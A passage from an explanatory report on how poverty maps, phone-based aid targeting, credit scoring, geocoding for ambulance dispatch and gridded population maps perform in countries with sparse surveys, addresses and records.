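Another weakness of Togo's map was that its makers had trained their model on surveys from neighbouring countries, because no recent survey was detailed enough to cover Togo's cantons. The correlation between the map's estimates and average consumption in each canton was 0.57, though the survey used for this check had few households in many cantons. A poor family in a canton that the map ranked 101st could not get rural Novissi payments whatever its phone records showed, and the programme's 53 percent exclusion error does not count such families.

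### The loss of survey ground truth

If interviewers avoid a district because of fighting, the model still estimates the district's wealth on the map, using what it has learned from similar-looking districts at peace. Families who have lost their cattle and savings then appear as well-off as before. Gaps in phone surveys are harder to see. In Togo, only 35 percent of the numbers drawn led to a completed interview. The researchers gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who had not answered, but they could judge the resemblance only by phone use.

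The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) supplied the survey data for Togo's map and for seven of the ten countries' maps in the urban-rural study. The programme has surveyed households in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The United States paid for most of it until February 2025, when the Trump administration ended a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029. This stopped more than two dozen surveys already under way, as Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports. New researchers could no longer apply for the existing data either, according to King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*.

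The programme has partly recovered. The DHS Program says the Gates Foundation gave it a three-year emergency grant in July 2025, mainly to keep its website and data available and to help finish some surveys. Other donors and host countries are paying to complete selected surveys. Registration has reopened, and The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced in January that new surveys were under way. But the grant runs out in 2028, and PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that experts were still discussing in May 2026 how to make the surveys sustainable.

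The archive of more than 470 surveys is still available, so researchers can keep making maps. The damage will be gradual and hard to see, because a map made from this year's images looks current even if the model was trained on a ten-year-old survey. If a relief agency has since installed metal roofs in a poor district, the model may treat them as a sign of wealth, and without a new survey nobody can measure the error. One cancelled survey can also affect several countries, as Togo's reliance on its neighbours shows.

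Phone models are less exposed to this loss because they need only a survey small enough for an aid agency to fund on its own. Aiken and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews, and the 5,000 interviews in Bangladesh cost $46,600. A typical DHS survey covers 20,000 to 60,000 households, so few agencies could replace one.

### Whether the speed is worth it

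The best argument for Novissi's method is that it was ready when people needed money. The government expanded the programme within about two months of the phone survey, during a pandemic that made it risky to send enumerators door to door. An equal split of the roughly $4 million rural budget would have given each of the 154,238 registrants $26, and Aiken and colleagues calculate that concentrating the money on the poorest did more good. They recommend phone data as a supplement for crises and for places with poor records, not as a replacement for surveys.

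The voter roll already listed occupations, so the government could have put farm workers first instead of using the phone model. In the rural programme, this rule would have had an exclusion error of 59 percent, compared with the phone model's 53 percent. Among 60,000 recipients, that is a difference of about 3,600 poor people. In the national simulation, the farming rule did slightly better than the phone model. It would also have needed no phone records, and an official could have explained it in one sentence. The first-phase rule would have done worse than a lottery at finding the rural poor, so the government needed to change it.

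The 3,600 people are a real gain that may justify the method in an emergency, but that gain has to be weighed against the use of everyone else's phone records. The researchers got consent from the people they interviewed before matching their answers to their phone records, but the companies handed over records for all 5.83 million active numbers, including whom each subscriber called and from which cell tower. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes, but they acknowledge that others can often identify some of the people in such data. In Bangladesh, the researchers asked every surveyed household for permission, and the companies computed the features, so the raw records never left them. A government could copy this by asking for consent when people register and scoring only those who agree. It would also have to offer another way to qualify, because consent means little if people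 who refuse lose the money.

A refusal based on phone records is harder to explain than one based on a register. A family in Telangana can prove that it does not own a car, but a Togolese applicant's call records may be accurate and still produce the wrong score, in which case she has no entry to correct. The researchers tried one simple phone rule, paying whoever spent least on calls and texts, but in the rural programme it was barely better than a lottery.

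In October 2024, the Bangladesh researchers surveyed 1,100 households in villages that had received payments under both the community ranking and the phone method. Respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the ranking fair than the phone method, even though the payments were about $9 under the ranking and about $300 under the phone method. The comparison somewhat favours the ranking, because its payments were more recent and residents had attended a meeting about them, while the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

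## Credit scoring with incomplete credit and identity records

A lender finds out within weeks or months whether a borrower repaid, so its own loans provide the ground truth for its credit-scoring model. An aid agency has no equivalent, because it can't tell from its cash payments whether the recipients were poor. But the lender can't tell from its loans whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the repayment records that lenders share are sometimes wrong.

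### From past loans to a score

A credit bureau (in Kenya, a credit reference bureau) collects loan records from many lenders and sells them reports on each borrower. A model, often a logistic regression, estimates the probability of default from features such as missed payments, current debts and the age of the oldest loan. Like Kenya's means test, it adds up weighted traits, but the total is the logarithm of the odds that the borrower will repay. Lenders usually rescale this into points. Suppose that odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent chance of default, are worth 600 points, and that every 40 points doubles the odds:

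score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds of repayment ÷ 9)

A 15 percent chance of default then gives 573 points, and a 25 percent chance gives 537.

If a borrower has a thin credit file, the model relies mostly on how similar people have behaved. Suppose a lender believes that market traders default on 25 percent of their loans, and it weights this belief as if each trader had already taken eight loans and defaulted on two. After n actual loans, its estimate of a trader's default risk is (2 + her defaults)/(8 + n). She would have to repay six loans without a default to bring the estimate below 15 percent, but a lender that refuses everybody above 15 percent would never give her the first loan.

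A trader's repayments also have to reach the credit bureau. In Kenya, *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* define credit information as "any positive or negative information" bearing on creditworthiness. But if lenders report only defaults, a trader who has repaid six loans looks the same in the bureau's records as one who has never borrowed.

### How many people have a file

Up-to-date coverage figures are hard to find. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports gave the share of adults on file in each country, but the Bank discontinued them in 2021. More recent figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank countries.

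In India, about 183 million people monitor their own scores at TransUnion CIBIL, one of the country's four credit bureaus, according to Lokmat Times' *India's credit awareness reach new heights*. That is under a fifth of Indian adults, but the bureau also has files on people who never check their scores. In Kenya, a senior official said that almost eight million people had been negatively listed for bad debts, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Explains Why CRB Still Lists Kenyans After Debt Clearance*. That is roughly a quarter of adults, and it excludes borrowers who always repaid. Nigerian officials instead quote the number of people with a national ID number, which was over 100 million in June 2024. Many of them may never have had a formal loan.

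### Loans that nobody made

Lenders train their models on the loans they granted. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) explains that this sample is biased because it doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a lender offers loans of 100 shillings. It earns 15 shillings when a borrower repays and loses 85 when one defaults. If a share p of borrowers default, its average profit per loan is

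15(1 − p) − 85p = 15 − 100p

A hypothetical lender breaks even when 15 percent of its borrowers default. Only 10 percent of the market traders in one town would default, so lending to them would earn an average of 5 shillings a loan. But the few traders in the lender's old data borrowed during a drought, so its model predicts that 25 percent of the town's traders will default. The lender therefore expects to lose an average of 10 shillings a loan and refuses all 10,000 traders who apply, including 9,000 who would have repaid. It gives up 50,000 shillings in profit. Next year's training data contain no new loans to traders, so the estimate stays at 25 percent.

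If the lender makes the opposite mistake and assumes that taxi drivers default at 10 percent when the true rate is 25 percent, it lends to them, loses money and raises its estimate. Over time, the errors that remain are mostly those that lead it to reject people. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal these errors either, because the lender tests its model only on loans it granted.

Statisticians have tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which guesses the likely outcome for each refused applicant and adds these guesses to the training data. Kozodoi's version labels the refused applicants in several rounds, and it improved the final model on a real loan dataset. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a similar method that uses a simple model to label the refused applicants and a different kind of model for the final score, so one model's bias is less likely to reinforce itself.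 The method labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores and adds more bad outcomes than good ones.

That is sensible if refused applicants are riskier on average. But it wouldn't help the traders, because the labelling model was trained on the same drought-year loans and would probably label many of them as defaulters. Reject inference can make better use of a lender's existing data, but it doesn't add repayment records for applicants who were refused loans.

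The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of traders. With 400 loans, it should see about 40 defaults, and its estimate of the default rate would usually fall between 7 and 13 percent, safely below the break-even rate. A sample of 100 would be too small, because the range would be about 4 to 16 percent. If the traders were as risky as the model predicts, the 400-loan trial would lose about 4,000 shillings. At their true default rate, it would earn 2,000, and the lender could make another 48,000 by serving the rest. A lender may still not want to pay for such a trial, because once the traders' repayments appear at the bureau, rival lenders can use them to win over the best customers.

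### Other people's debts and old debts

Credit files can also list debts that borrowers don't owe. A false match can put a stranger's loan on a borrower's file, as it put a stranger's car on Bismillah Bee's. A loan that an impostor takes out in the borrower's name also appears on the file, and better matching would not remove it, because it carries the borrower's details. If a lender doesn't report a repayment, a debt the borrower has paid off still appears as unpaid.

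The credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL received 2,294,855 complaints in the year to March 2025. Its *Regulatory Disclosures* sort complaints by whether the issue arose at a lender or at the bureau. IANS's *CIBIL receives over 22 lakh complaints in 2024-25* links 580,259 of them to the bureau's own errors, though some of these complaints may have been unfounded. The other 1.7 million, or three-quarters, concerned issues at lenders, most of which the bureau can't prevent by improving its own software.

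Few borrowers take a complaint further. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25* (2025) records 4,585 complaints to its ombudsmen about all four bureaus, or about one for every 500 that TransUnion CIBIL alone received. Of the 4,585, 84 percent concerned loans. The ombudsmen received 3,847 complaints about bureaus the year before and 1,039 the year before that, but the 1,039 covers only seven months because they could not take these complaints until September 2022. These figures don't measure how often credit files are wrong, because borrowers who have never looked at their files won't complain about them, and complaints can rise simply because more people are checking.

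India's central bank has tightened several rules:

- Since January 2025, lenders have had to report to the bureaus at least every two weeks instead of monthly. If they comply, the average wait before a repayment is reported falls from about two weeks to one.
- When the central bank cancelled a lender's licence, the lender could no longer send data to the bureaus, which left gaps in its customers' repayment histories. A rule of October 2024 gives such lenders a way to keep reporting.
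- In a dispute, the lender has 21 days and the bureau nine, and the borrower can claim compensation after that, according to TransUnion CIBIL's *Complaints and Escalations*.
- Since July 2026, ombudsmen have been able to award up to 3 million rupees for a resulting loss and 300,000 for distress and expenses, as Canara Bank's *Salient Features of The Reserve Bank Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026* explains.

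Enforcement has been mild so far. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) fined TransUnion CIBIL about 2.68 million rupees (roughly $30,000) on 31 August for breaking the rules on compensation for late corrections. The fine was a little over one rupee per complaint the bureau received in 2024–25.

The Standard's *Banks on the spot over erroneous CRB listings* reports that Jared Getenga, head of the Kenyan lenders' credit-sharing association, said most of the data sent to the country's three credit bureaus is inaccurate. He gave no error rate to support the claim. He blamed lenders who send updates only to the bureaus they know. If a bank reports a default to all three bureaus but the repayment to only one, the other two still list the debt. Individual cases are also hard to check. The Standard's *Man seeks CBK help over fictitious bank dealings, CRB listing* describes a man's complaint to the central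 bank, in which he alleged fictitious transactions in his account and two years of unlawful listing.

Kanali (2025) reports in *Kenya approves new tool to transform credit data quality* that in August 2025 the central bank authorised a tool from Getenga's association that lets lenders check their data before sending it. The tool should catch missing fields and impossible dates, but a loan taken out by an impostor can pass every such check.

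Under Kenya's rules, a borrower who defaults and later pays in full can stay listed for seven years. Susan Mang'eni, the official who gave the figure of eight million, partly blamed the pandemic and drought for the number of listings. A trader who missed payments in 2020 because the government had closed her market may find it hard to borrow until 2027, even though she has long since paid. Correcting the data would not help her, because the entry is accurate and the seven-year limit is a choice about how long to hold a default against someone.

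According to Creditinfo's *Consumer Rights* (2020), Kenyans who dispute an entry and disagree with the outcome can go to mediation, the courts or the central bank. They can also attach a statement of up to 100 words to their file. A loan officer may read the statement, but a model that scores only coded fields won't use it. The bureau may also charge for its investigation, apparently if the complaint is unfounded, which could deter borrowers who aren't sure they can prove their case.

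### Phone data and how people game it

When applicants have thin credit files, digital lenders score their phone use instead, much as Togo's aid programme did. The lenders, however, collect the data through an app on the applicant's phone. This helps people who have never borrowed, provided they own a smartphone. But people can change their phone use much more easily than their repayment history.

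*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how much Kenyans would change their phone use to get a better result. The researchers enrolled 1,557 adults who had smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards about the size of a typical digital loan at the time, $4.80.

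In control weeks, participants received the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for one type of behavior, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behavior was to change. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if its formula classed the participant as, for example, a high earner. The researchers chose at random who saw the formula. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example of a formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus another 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

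The researchers assume that each extra change takes more effort than the last, so people stop when a further change is no longer worth the reward:

change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost of changing it

The standard formula for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call. The estimated costs of changing these behaviors were 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, so a typical participant who knew the formula would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts but make only 1.3 more calls.

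The harm comes from differences in how easily people can game the formula. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could adjust the formula by a fixed amount. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits twice as easily as someone at the 10th, so the score partly measures skill at gaming. The researchers therefore built a second, "strategy-robust" formula that gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake. It subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, which should lead a typical participant to send about three fewer texts.

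The table compares the formulas across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics:

| Formula | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. The robust formula, when disclosed, had an error 9 percent higher than that of the undisclosed standard formula. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), found 23 and 8 percent with about a fifth as many weekly observations, so the result changed little with more data. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was too small to rule out chance.

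Both formulas were inaccurate even when hidden, with errors about as large as the average payment. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, partly because the participants were fairly similar and the app had recorded their phone use only briefly. A lender with a million customers and real repayment records should be able to predict better. The experiment shows that people game a formula and make it less accurate, but it included no repayments, so it doesn't show how many more loans would go bad.

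Participants who did not know the formula mostly guessed wrong. Those whom the app rewarded for looking like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though this could have been chance. Secrecy therefore seems to protect against casual gaming, but it is weaker against professionals. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from finding out which of their habits counted against them.

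### Whether digital lenders reach people the banks refuse

Digital lenders have reached people without salaries. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan around the time of the experiment. Only about 17 percent of Kenyan workers have a payslip, according to a more recent figure. If that share was similar at the time, more than a third of the borrowers had no payslip, even if every worker with a payslip had a digital loan.

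Taking a digital loan doesn't prove that a bank had refused the borrower. Some borrowers may also have had bank loans, and others may never have applied for one. Researchers could test whether digital loans add to what banks and relatives would have lent by comparing people just above a digital lender's credit score threshold with people just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, except that only those above the threshold could borrow from that lender. If they ended up with more credit in total, the digital loans added to their other borrowing. The lender would have to share its scores for researchers to make this comparison.

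The loans are also a poor substitute for bank loans. A trader can restock her vegetables with $4.80 but can't buy a freezer. Borrowers can pay annualised interest of more than 100 percent, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times*. At 100 percent, a one-month loan of $4.80 would cost 40 cents in interest.

There is little evidence on how credit scoring affects women and rural people, but some ways it could disadvantage them are clear. Rural women in Togo were less than half as likely as rural men to own a phone, and a woman who borrows through her husband's account builds his credit history instead of her own. Showing that a particular lender wrongly refuses more women would require its decisions broken down by sex, but lenders keep their models and applicant data private. The Kenyan experiment found that people who considered themselves good with technology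 could game the app about 9 percent more easily, but this difference is small and is weak evidence about any real lender.

Complaints provide little evidence about wrong credit scores. Only 10 percent of complaints to India's banking ombudsmen, on all subjects, came from rural areas, where most Indians live. The Reserve Bank thought this share low enough to survey people about the reasons. Rural customers may have fewer loans to complain about, or may not know that the ombudsman exists. In Kenya, the competition authority's rising caseload mainly concerned misleading claims and unconscionable conduct by digital lenders rather than wrong scores. Kenyan borrowers may also not know where to complain, because three regulators share responsibility for digital lending, as lenders point out in Kajilwa's *Digital lenders accuse Central Bank of overstepping mandate* (2025).

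A regulator could require each lender to report how often it refuses men and women, and the default rates of men and women accepted with scores just above the threshold. This would not require publishing any lender's model. If women just above the threshold default less often than men just above it, the lender is holding women to a stricter standard. Default rates for all borrowers would be less informative because they include people whom any lender would accept. The test covers only people who applied, and the harm from missing repayment data could be greatest in groups that have given up applying.

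### Scores tied to a national ID

Ghana and Nigeria want to build credit scores around their national ID numbers. A shared number should reduce false matches and make it harder for borrowers to disappear without repaying. A Ghanaian provider told researchers at ISSER, an institute at the University of Ghana, that a borrower could once get 20 SIM cards, take out a loan and disappear, but that every SIM is now linked to a Ghana Card.

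Ghana is further along. In late 2024 Mahamudu Bawumia, then vice-president, launched myCreditScore, a bureau that uses the Ghana Card as its identifier, according to NewsCenta's *Credit scoring system launched*. Bawumia said that 1.4 percent of lending in a pilot had gone bad, compared with a national average of 20.7 percent in 2023, as Graphic Online's *myCreditScore* reports. The comparison is weak evidence that the score works, because the pilot's loans had probably had less time to go bad and its borrowers may have been safer to begin with. To test the score, a lender would have to compare loans made with and without it to similar applicants.

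Critics of the plan argued on the news site Citi Newsroom that Ghana's real problem was patchy and infrequent reporting by lenders, and that the existing bureaus were already receiving Ghana Card numbers. An ID number can't add a repayment to a borrower's file if the lender never reports it. Later events partly support the critics. In August 2025 the central bank allowed bureaus to start credit scoring, citing better historical data (NewsCenta (2025)). But in February 2026 it still had to direct lenders to submit their data to the three licensed bureaus, according to the trade group BIIA.

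The state-owned Nigerian Consumer Credit Corporation (CREDICORP) began working with Nigeria's ID authority in 2024 (Nairametrics, *CREDICORP, NIMC team up to fast track credit score for Nigerians*, 2024). In June 2025, CREDICORP's head, Uzoma Nwagba, announced plans for a central bureau that would tie every credit score to the national ID number and require all lenders to report repayments (Mustapha, *Nigeria To Link Credit Scores To National Identification Number*). Every adult would get a score based on financial and other data, which he said was "not optional" (News Express, *Fed Govt to link credit scores to NIN*). The announcement did not include evidence that the scores would be accurate.

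If lenders do report every loan, Nigerians who repay small loans could build up a history that any bank can see. But people without an ID number would go from having a thin credit file to having none. EFInA, a Nigerian organisation that promotes access to finance, has warned that the link could shut out millions of poor people, according to BusinessDay. The plan also makes a wrong entry more harmful. Nwagba said that defaulters could have trouble renewing a passport or driving licence or renting a house, so an impostor's loan in a Nigerian's file could cause these problems as well as prevent them from borrowing.

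## Emergency response without addresses, population counts or river gauges

An ambulance dispatcher must first find out where the caller is, and has only minutes to do so, whereas a borrower has weeks to dispute a wrong entry on her credit file. When a river rises, relief agencies have to work out which places will flood and how many people live there. Software helps with both ambulance dispatch and flood relief, but it relies on addresses, census counts and river measurements that many of the most exposed places lack.

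### From a spoken landmark to an ambulance

Suppose Sunita Pawar, an invented caller, dials 108, the ambulance number in most Indian states, because her father has collapsed. Her street has no name, so she says they live behind the Hanuman temple in Niman Nagar, in the town of Dhule. If the control room uses a geocoder, her call goes through four steps:

1. The dispatcher types what he hears, in whatever spelling seems right.
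2. The geocoder splits the text into parts and looks for each part in its database of places.
3. If the database contains the house or street, the geocoder returns its position. Otherwise it falls back on the smallest area it recognises, such as the neighbourhood, the postcode area or the whole district, and returns the centre of that area.
4. The dispatch program sends the nearest free ambulance to the point it has received.

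Geocoders return the centre of a district in the same format as a doorstep, with a latitude and a longitude. Programs often give these to six decimal places, which implies a precision of about 11 centimetres. Most geocoders also return a label for the type of match, but a dispatch program that keeps only the coordinates discards that label. The program may then also choose the wrong ambulance, because it looks for the one nearest to the district's centre instead of the one nearest to the emergency.

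*What is the right addressing scheme for India?* (2018) estimates that only about 30 percent of Indian addresses follow a structured format, such as a house number, street and town. It also gives the median area of an Indian postcode as 179 square kilometres. In a circle of that area, a randomly placed home is on average 5 kilometres from the centre. An ambulance travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs another ten minutes to cover that distance, even if the crew knows which way to go.

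In much of the world, address searches used to routinely return a large area instead of a precise location. *A cross-sectional ecological analysis of international and sub-national health inequalities* (Dotse-Gborgbortsi, Wardrop and colleagues, 2018) compared commercial suppliers' descriptions of their own coverage. In 74 of 183 countries, the geocoder from Esri, a large maker of mapping software, gave imprecise locations for addresses, such as the centre of an administrative area. Coverage has probably improved since.

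### How far off the points are

The best measurements for India come from parcel deliveries. Singh, Devanapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Geo-Spatially Informed Models for Geocoding Unstructured Addresses*, tested several geocoders on addresses from Flipkart, an Indian online retailer. They took the typical position that couriers had recorded at each address as the true one. The table shows the share of addresses that each geocoder placed within a given distance of it:

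| Geocoder | 100 m | 500 m | 1 km | 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.8% | 59.1% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| Flipkart's existing system | 64.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Flipkart's best new model | 77.2% | 91.2% | 93.3% | 94.6% |

Google's geocoder placed about one address in six more than 2 kilometres from its true location. Flipkart's models divide the map into small hexagons and predict which one an address belongs to. They did much better because they had learned from millions of past deliveries which words go with which places, so "behind the Hanuman temple" can help even if no map shows the temple.

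The new model placed many more addresses within 100 metres of their correct location, but the share more than 2 kilometres off stayed at about 5 percent. The improvement helps couriers, but an ambulance crew would care more about the large errors. The test also included only addresses with more than 20 past deliveries, and a hamlet where nobody shops online has no delivery records to train such a model.

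For comparison, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *MESSY STREETS*, tested 12 geocoders on untidy addresses copied from websites. Google placed 88 percent of them within about 600 metres of the correct location. North America and Europe supplied 92 percent of the addresses and Asia 4 percent. The published breakdown does not list Africa. The two tests used different kinds of addresses, so the gap between 88 percent and Flipkart's 59 percent only roughly indicates how much worse Google does in India.

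Google returned a point for every address in that test. Nominatim, a free geocoder, returned nothing for 32 percent of them, because a single word it doesn't recognise can make the whole search fail. Gaere and von Wangenheim count this as a weakness, and for most uses it is, but in an emergency a dispatcher who gets no result at least knows to ask again.

A geocoder's match label does not always reveal a wrong location either. *Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) tested three geocoders on 24,501 places in Puerto Rico where drivers had delivered food during the pandemic. It asked each geocoder for the address at a place, then asked the same geocoder to locate that address. Google found a street address for 13,221 of the places, but it located 10 percent of those addresses more than 2 kilometres from the starting point. The rate was 0.5 percent for another commercial geocoder and 0.04 percent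 for one that volunteers maintain. All 30 results that were off by more than 10 kilometres carried their geocoder's strongest precision label.

Padilla's test needs no human checker, so an ambulance service could run it on places its crews have already visited. But the test uses addresses the geocoder produced, which should be easier to locate than a caller's description. It also can't detect a geocoder that makes the same mistake in both directions.

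African measurements are scarcer and cruder. Dotse-Gborgbortsi and colleagues looked up 984 health facilities in Ghana's Eastern Region by name and counted any point inside the region as a success, so even the centre of a district would have counted. The success rate was still low overall, and only 71 percent for hospitals, the easiest type to find. It was much higher for schools in Lagos. The researchers found no clear sign that success rates were lower in poorer parts of Lagos, and the evidence for such a pattern in Ghana was mixed.

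How much a location error matters depends on what the location is used for. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) compared two ways of geocoding Indian companies and found a median gap of 1.58 kilometres. The paper reasonably treated this as minor, because it only needed to place each company in the right administrative block, and a typical block is about 20 kilometres across. An error of the same size would be serious for an ambulance crew, who would still have to search for the patient when they arrived.

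### What is known about ambulances

There is little evidence that a geocoder or any other AI system has sent ambulances to the wrong place in Africa or South Asia. Padilla names emergency dispatch as a use at risk, but he measured food deliveries. The delays researchers have documented mostly come from missing addresses themselves, and they occur when people, rather than AI systems, try to find the location.

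In *Challenges locating the scene of emergency*, ambulance staff in Rwanda described delays in finding emergencies when the caller or dispatcher does not know the area well. They and the crew may need several phone calls to agree on a location. The study is based on interviews, so it explains how the delays arise but not how many minutes they add. A geocoder trained on local landmarks could help a dispatcher who is new to the area, but one that returns a district centre with high confidence could make things worse if the dispatcher then stops asking questions.

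In Nairobi, the average ambulance response took 162 minutes before the company Flare launched in 2017, and Flare's own average is now 15 minutes, according to Slice of MIT's *What If You Fell Ill and Couldn’t Call an Ambulance?*. The article, an alumni magazine's profile of one of Flare's founders, compares the whole city with one company's patients. Flare also connects callers to ambulances with different owners, which may matter more than finding the address. In the early 2020s, Nairobi had 42 ambulances, 14 providers and nine separate dispatch centres, so knowing a caller's location was little use if the centre they rang had no free ambulance.

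Ambulance services could measure the problem cheaply by recording both where the program sent the crew and where the crew found the patient. The distance between the two points would be the error. The services could then check whether it was larger in informal settlements or villages.

### Codes in place of street names

Digital address grids give every spot on the map a code, whether or not it has a street. India's postal department launched one called DIGIPIN in 2025. It lays a square of 36 degrees by 36 degrees over the country, divides it into 16 smaller squares and gives each one a symbol. It then divides each of those into 16 again, and so on, until the code has ten symbols. The side of the final square is

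36 ÷ 4¹⁰ = 0.000034 degrees

or about 3.8 metres from north to south. Ghana's system, which dates from 2017, uses letters for the region and district, followed by numbers that identify a five-metre square. The private company what3words divides the world into 57 trillion squares and names each with three words. People have used it to locate homes in Brazilian favelas without conventional addresses, as Dotse-Gborgbortsi and colleagues mention.

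These codes solve the problem of naming a place. Somebody can look up the code for a tent in a relief camp without waiting for a council to agree on a street name. DIGIPIN also avoids the spelling differences that make written addresses hard for software to match.

When a dispatcher mishears a code, the effect depends on the system. In DIGIPIN, a wrong last symbol moves the point by at most 16 metres, which is harmless, but a wrong first symbol moves it by hundreds of kilometres or more. Neighbouring what3words squares have unrelated names, so a misheard word usually gives a point far away. A dispatcher who knows the caller's town will notice the error, but one who has only the three words may not.

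Sunita still has to know her code. If her phone can find its position, it could in principle send the coordinates directly to a control room equipped to receive them. The code is more useful when she has to read it aloud, or when somebody has painted it on her door. If she has a basic phone and an unmarked door, she still has to describe the temple. A grid code also doesn't show which floor she lives on or which lane is wide enough for an ambulance.

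Adding codes to existing records can also make a wrong location look more precise than the original address. If an agency assigns the codes by geocoding the written addresses on an old list, a family that the geocoder wrongly placed at the district centre will get a valid code for a four-metre square there.

### How a population map can lose a village

Census totals usually cover whole districts or similar units, and floods don't follow their boundaries. Gridded population maps divide the land into small cells, often 100 metres or a kilometre across, and share out each district's people among them:

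people in a cell = district census count × cell's weight ÷ sum of all weights in the district

The weights come from things that suggest where people live, such as buildings in satellite images, roads or lights at night. Suppose a district of 10,000 people contains a town, a village and a hamlet under trees, with five people to a building everywhere. The program uses the number of buildings it detects as the weight. It finds all 1,400 in the town, half of the 400 in the village and none of the 200 in the hamlet:

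| Place | Actual population | Weight | Population on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 7,000 | 1,400 | 8,750 |
| Village | 2,000 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Hamlet | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| District | 10,000 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

A river then floods the village and the hamlet. An agency that relies on the map sends 1,250 rations for 3,000 people, and every ration goes to the village. The map's district total is correct, so comparing it with the census would not reveal the error.

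An incomplete census causes a different error. If enumerators had missed the hamlet but the program had detected every building, it would divide the 9,000 people counted among the three places in the right proportions. The hamlet would get 900, and each place would be 10 percent short. Better images would fix the first error but not this one, which requires a better count.

*Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that in one rural area of Malawi, two older maps found only 4 and 6 percent of the buildings, while a newer map made from sharper images found 84 percent. Some population maps avoid showing zero people where buildings were missed by giving every piece of land a small weight, but this also places people where nobody lives.

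### Testing the maps against dams

When a government builds a large dam, officials record how many people they have to move, which gives a rural headcount independent of the census. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) collected these numbers for 307 dams in 35 countries in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They compared them with the number of people that five global population maps showed inside each reservoir's outline five to nine years before the dam was completed.

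All five maps showed far too few people. WorldPop, from the University of Southampton, was closest, at 53 percent below the reported total, and GHS-POP, from the European Commission, was furthest, at 84 percent below. The other three were 65 to 68 percent below. If dam authorities understate how many people they displace, the true gap is larger.

The maps have improved, however. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 percent in its map for 2000 to 32 percent in its map for 2010, the last year the study covers. The results also provide little evidence about Africa and South Asia, because China had 203 of the dams and four other countries outside those regions had 55. The remaining 30 countries had 49 in total. In Ghana and Lesotho, some of the maps showed too many people.

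In *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence from dams, pointing out that people may leave long before a dam opens. At one German site, the authorities bought the settlements almost 30 years before completion, so a later map showing nobody there could have been right. Láng-Ritter and colleagues got similar results with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion, which answers part of this objection but would not cover a gap of 30 years.

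Koebe and colleagues also note that percentage errors look dramatic at tiny sites, such as one where about 13 people lived. This weakens the study's results for individual countries but hardly affects the overall shortfalls, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues added up the people at all the sites before comparing the totals. The study's dependence on China is a more serious problem. Without the Chinese dams, WorldPop's shortfall rises from 53 to 71 percent, while that of another map, GRUMP, falls from 67 to 12 percent. The study's ranking of the maps and its advice to prefer WorldPop are therefore unreliable.

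The makers of the maps raise a more damaging objection in WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*. Their programs often use one fixed map of lakes and rivers for every year. If that map already shows the reservoir, the program puts nobody in the valley, even in years when the village was still there. Errors at dam sites would then be a poor guide to errors in ordinary villages. The mapmakers also report that the differences largely disappear if the comparison includes the land within 5 kilometres of the reservoir, which suggests that the maps had placed most of the missing people a short distance away.

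Láng-Ritter and colleagues asked in their article whether world population totals might miss a significant number of people. In November 2026 they added a note, published by Aalto University in *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. The study is therefore weak evidence that censuses have missed huge numbers of villagers, but better evidence that the older maps were unreliable at the scale of a single valley.

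A 5-kilometre error in a population map makes little difference to a ministry ordering vaccines for a province, but it matters for flood relief because the flooded strip along a river may be only a kilometre or two wide. If the map places the residents of a riverside hamlet in a town on higher ground, the relief agency will conclude that the hamlet needs no boats.

### Forecasting floods on rivers without gauges

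A conventional flood model calculates how rain falling on one watershed, the land that drains into a river, turns into river flow. Engineers adjust the model until it reproduces years of flow measurements from that watershed. Many rivers in poorer countries have no gauge, so engineers lack the measurements they need to adjust the model.

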